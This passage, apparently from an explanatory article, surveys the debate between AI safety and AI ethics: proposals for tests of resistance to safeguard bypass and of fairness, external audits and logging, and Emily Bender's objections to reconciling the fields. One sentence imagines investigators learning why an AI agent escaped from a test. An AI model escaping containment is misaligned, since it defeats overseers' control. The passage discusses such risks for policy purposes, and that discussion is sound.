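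Roytburg and Miller propose tests that a model passes only if it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats groups of people fairly. They also want conferences to require technical and social scientists to write papers together. Safety researchers' methods for looking inside a model could help auditors find discrimination, and ethics researchers know how to involve the public in deciding which values a system should follow. Roytburg and Miller are too harsh when they complain that landmark international safety reports largely neglect bias, since the first International AI Safety Report has a section on it.

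Outside audits and proper records could help address both present harms and existential risk, even if people disagree about superintelligence. If a company had to log what its software did and let inspectors read the logs, a tenant the software wrongly rejected could find out why, and investigators could find out why an agent had escaped from a test.

Bender rejects a reconciliation between AI safety and AI ethics. In a 2023 essay, which OODA Loop reproduces in part, she calls journalists' descriptions of a "schism" between the two ahistorical. In her view, AI ethics addresses actual harms and AI safety is concerned with fantasies of all-powerful machines, so a compromise would treat the fantasies as half true. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and denies that "AI" refers to any coherent set of technologies. If she is right, a single policy for "AI risk" makes little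 sense, and governments should write separate rules for face recognition, chatbots and software that screens tenants.

Her first objection depends on whether the danger is a fantasy, which is the point in dispute. The second is more practical. A city can ban its police from using face recognition without taking any view on superintelligence, and campaigners for such a ban may lose time and some allies if they first have to agree about superintelligence.
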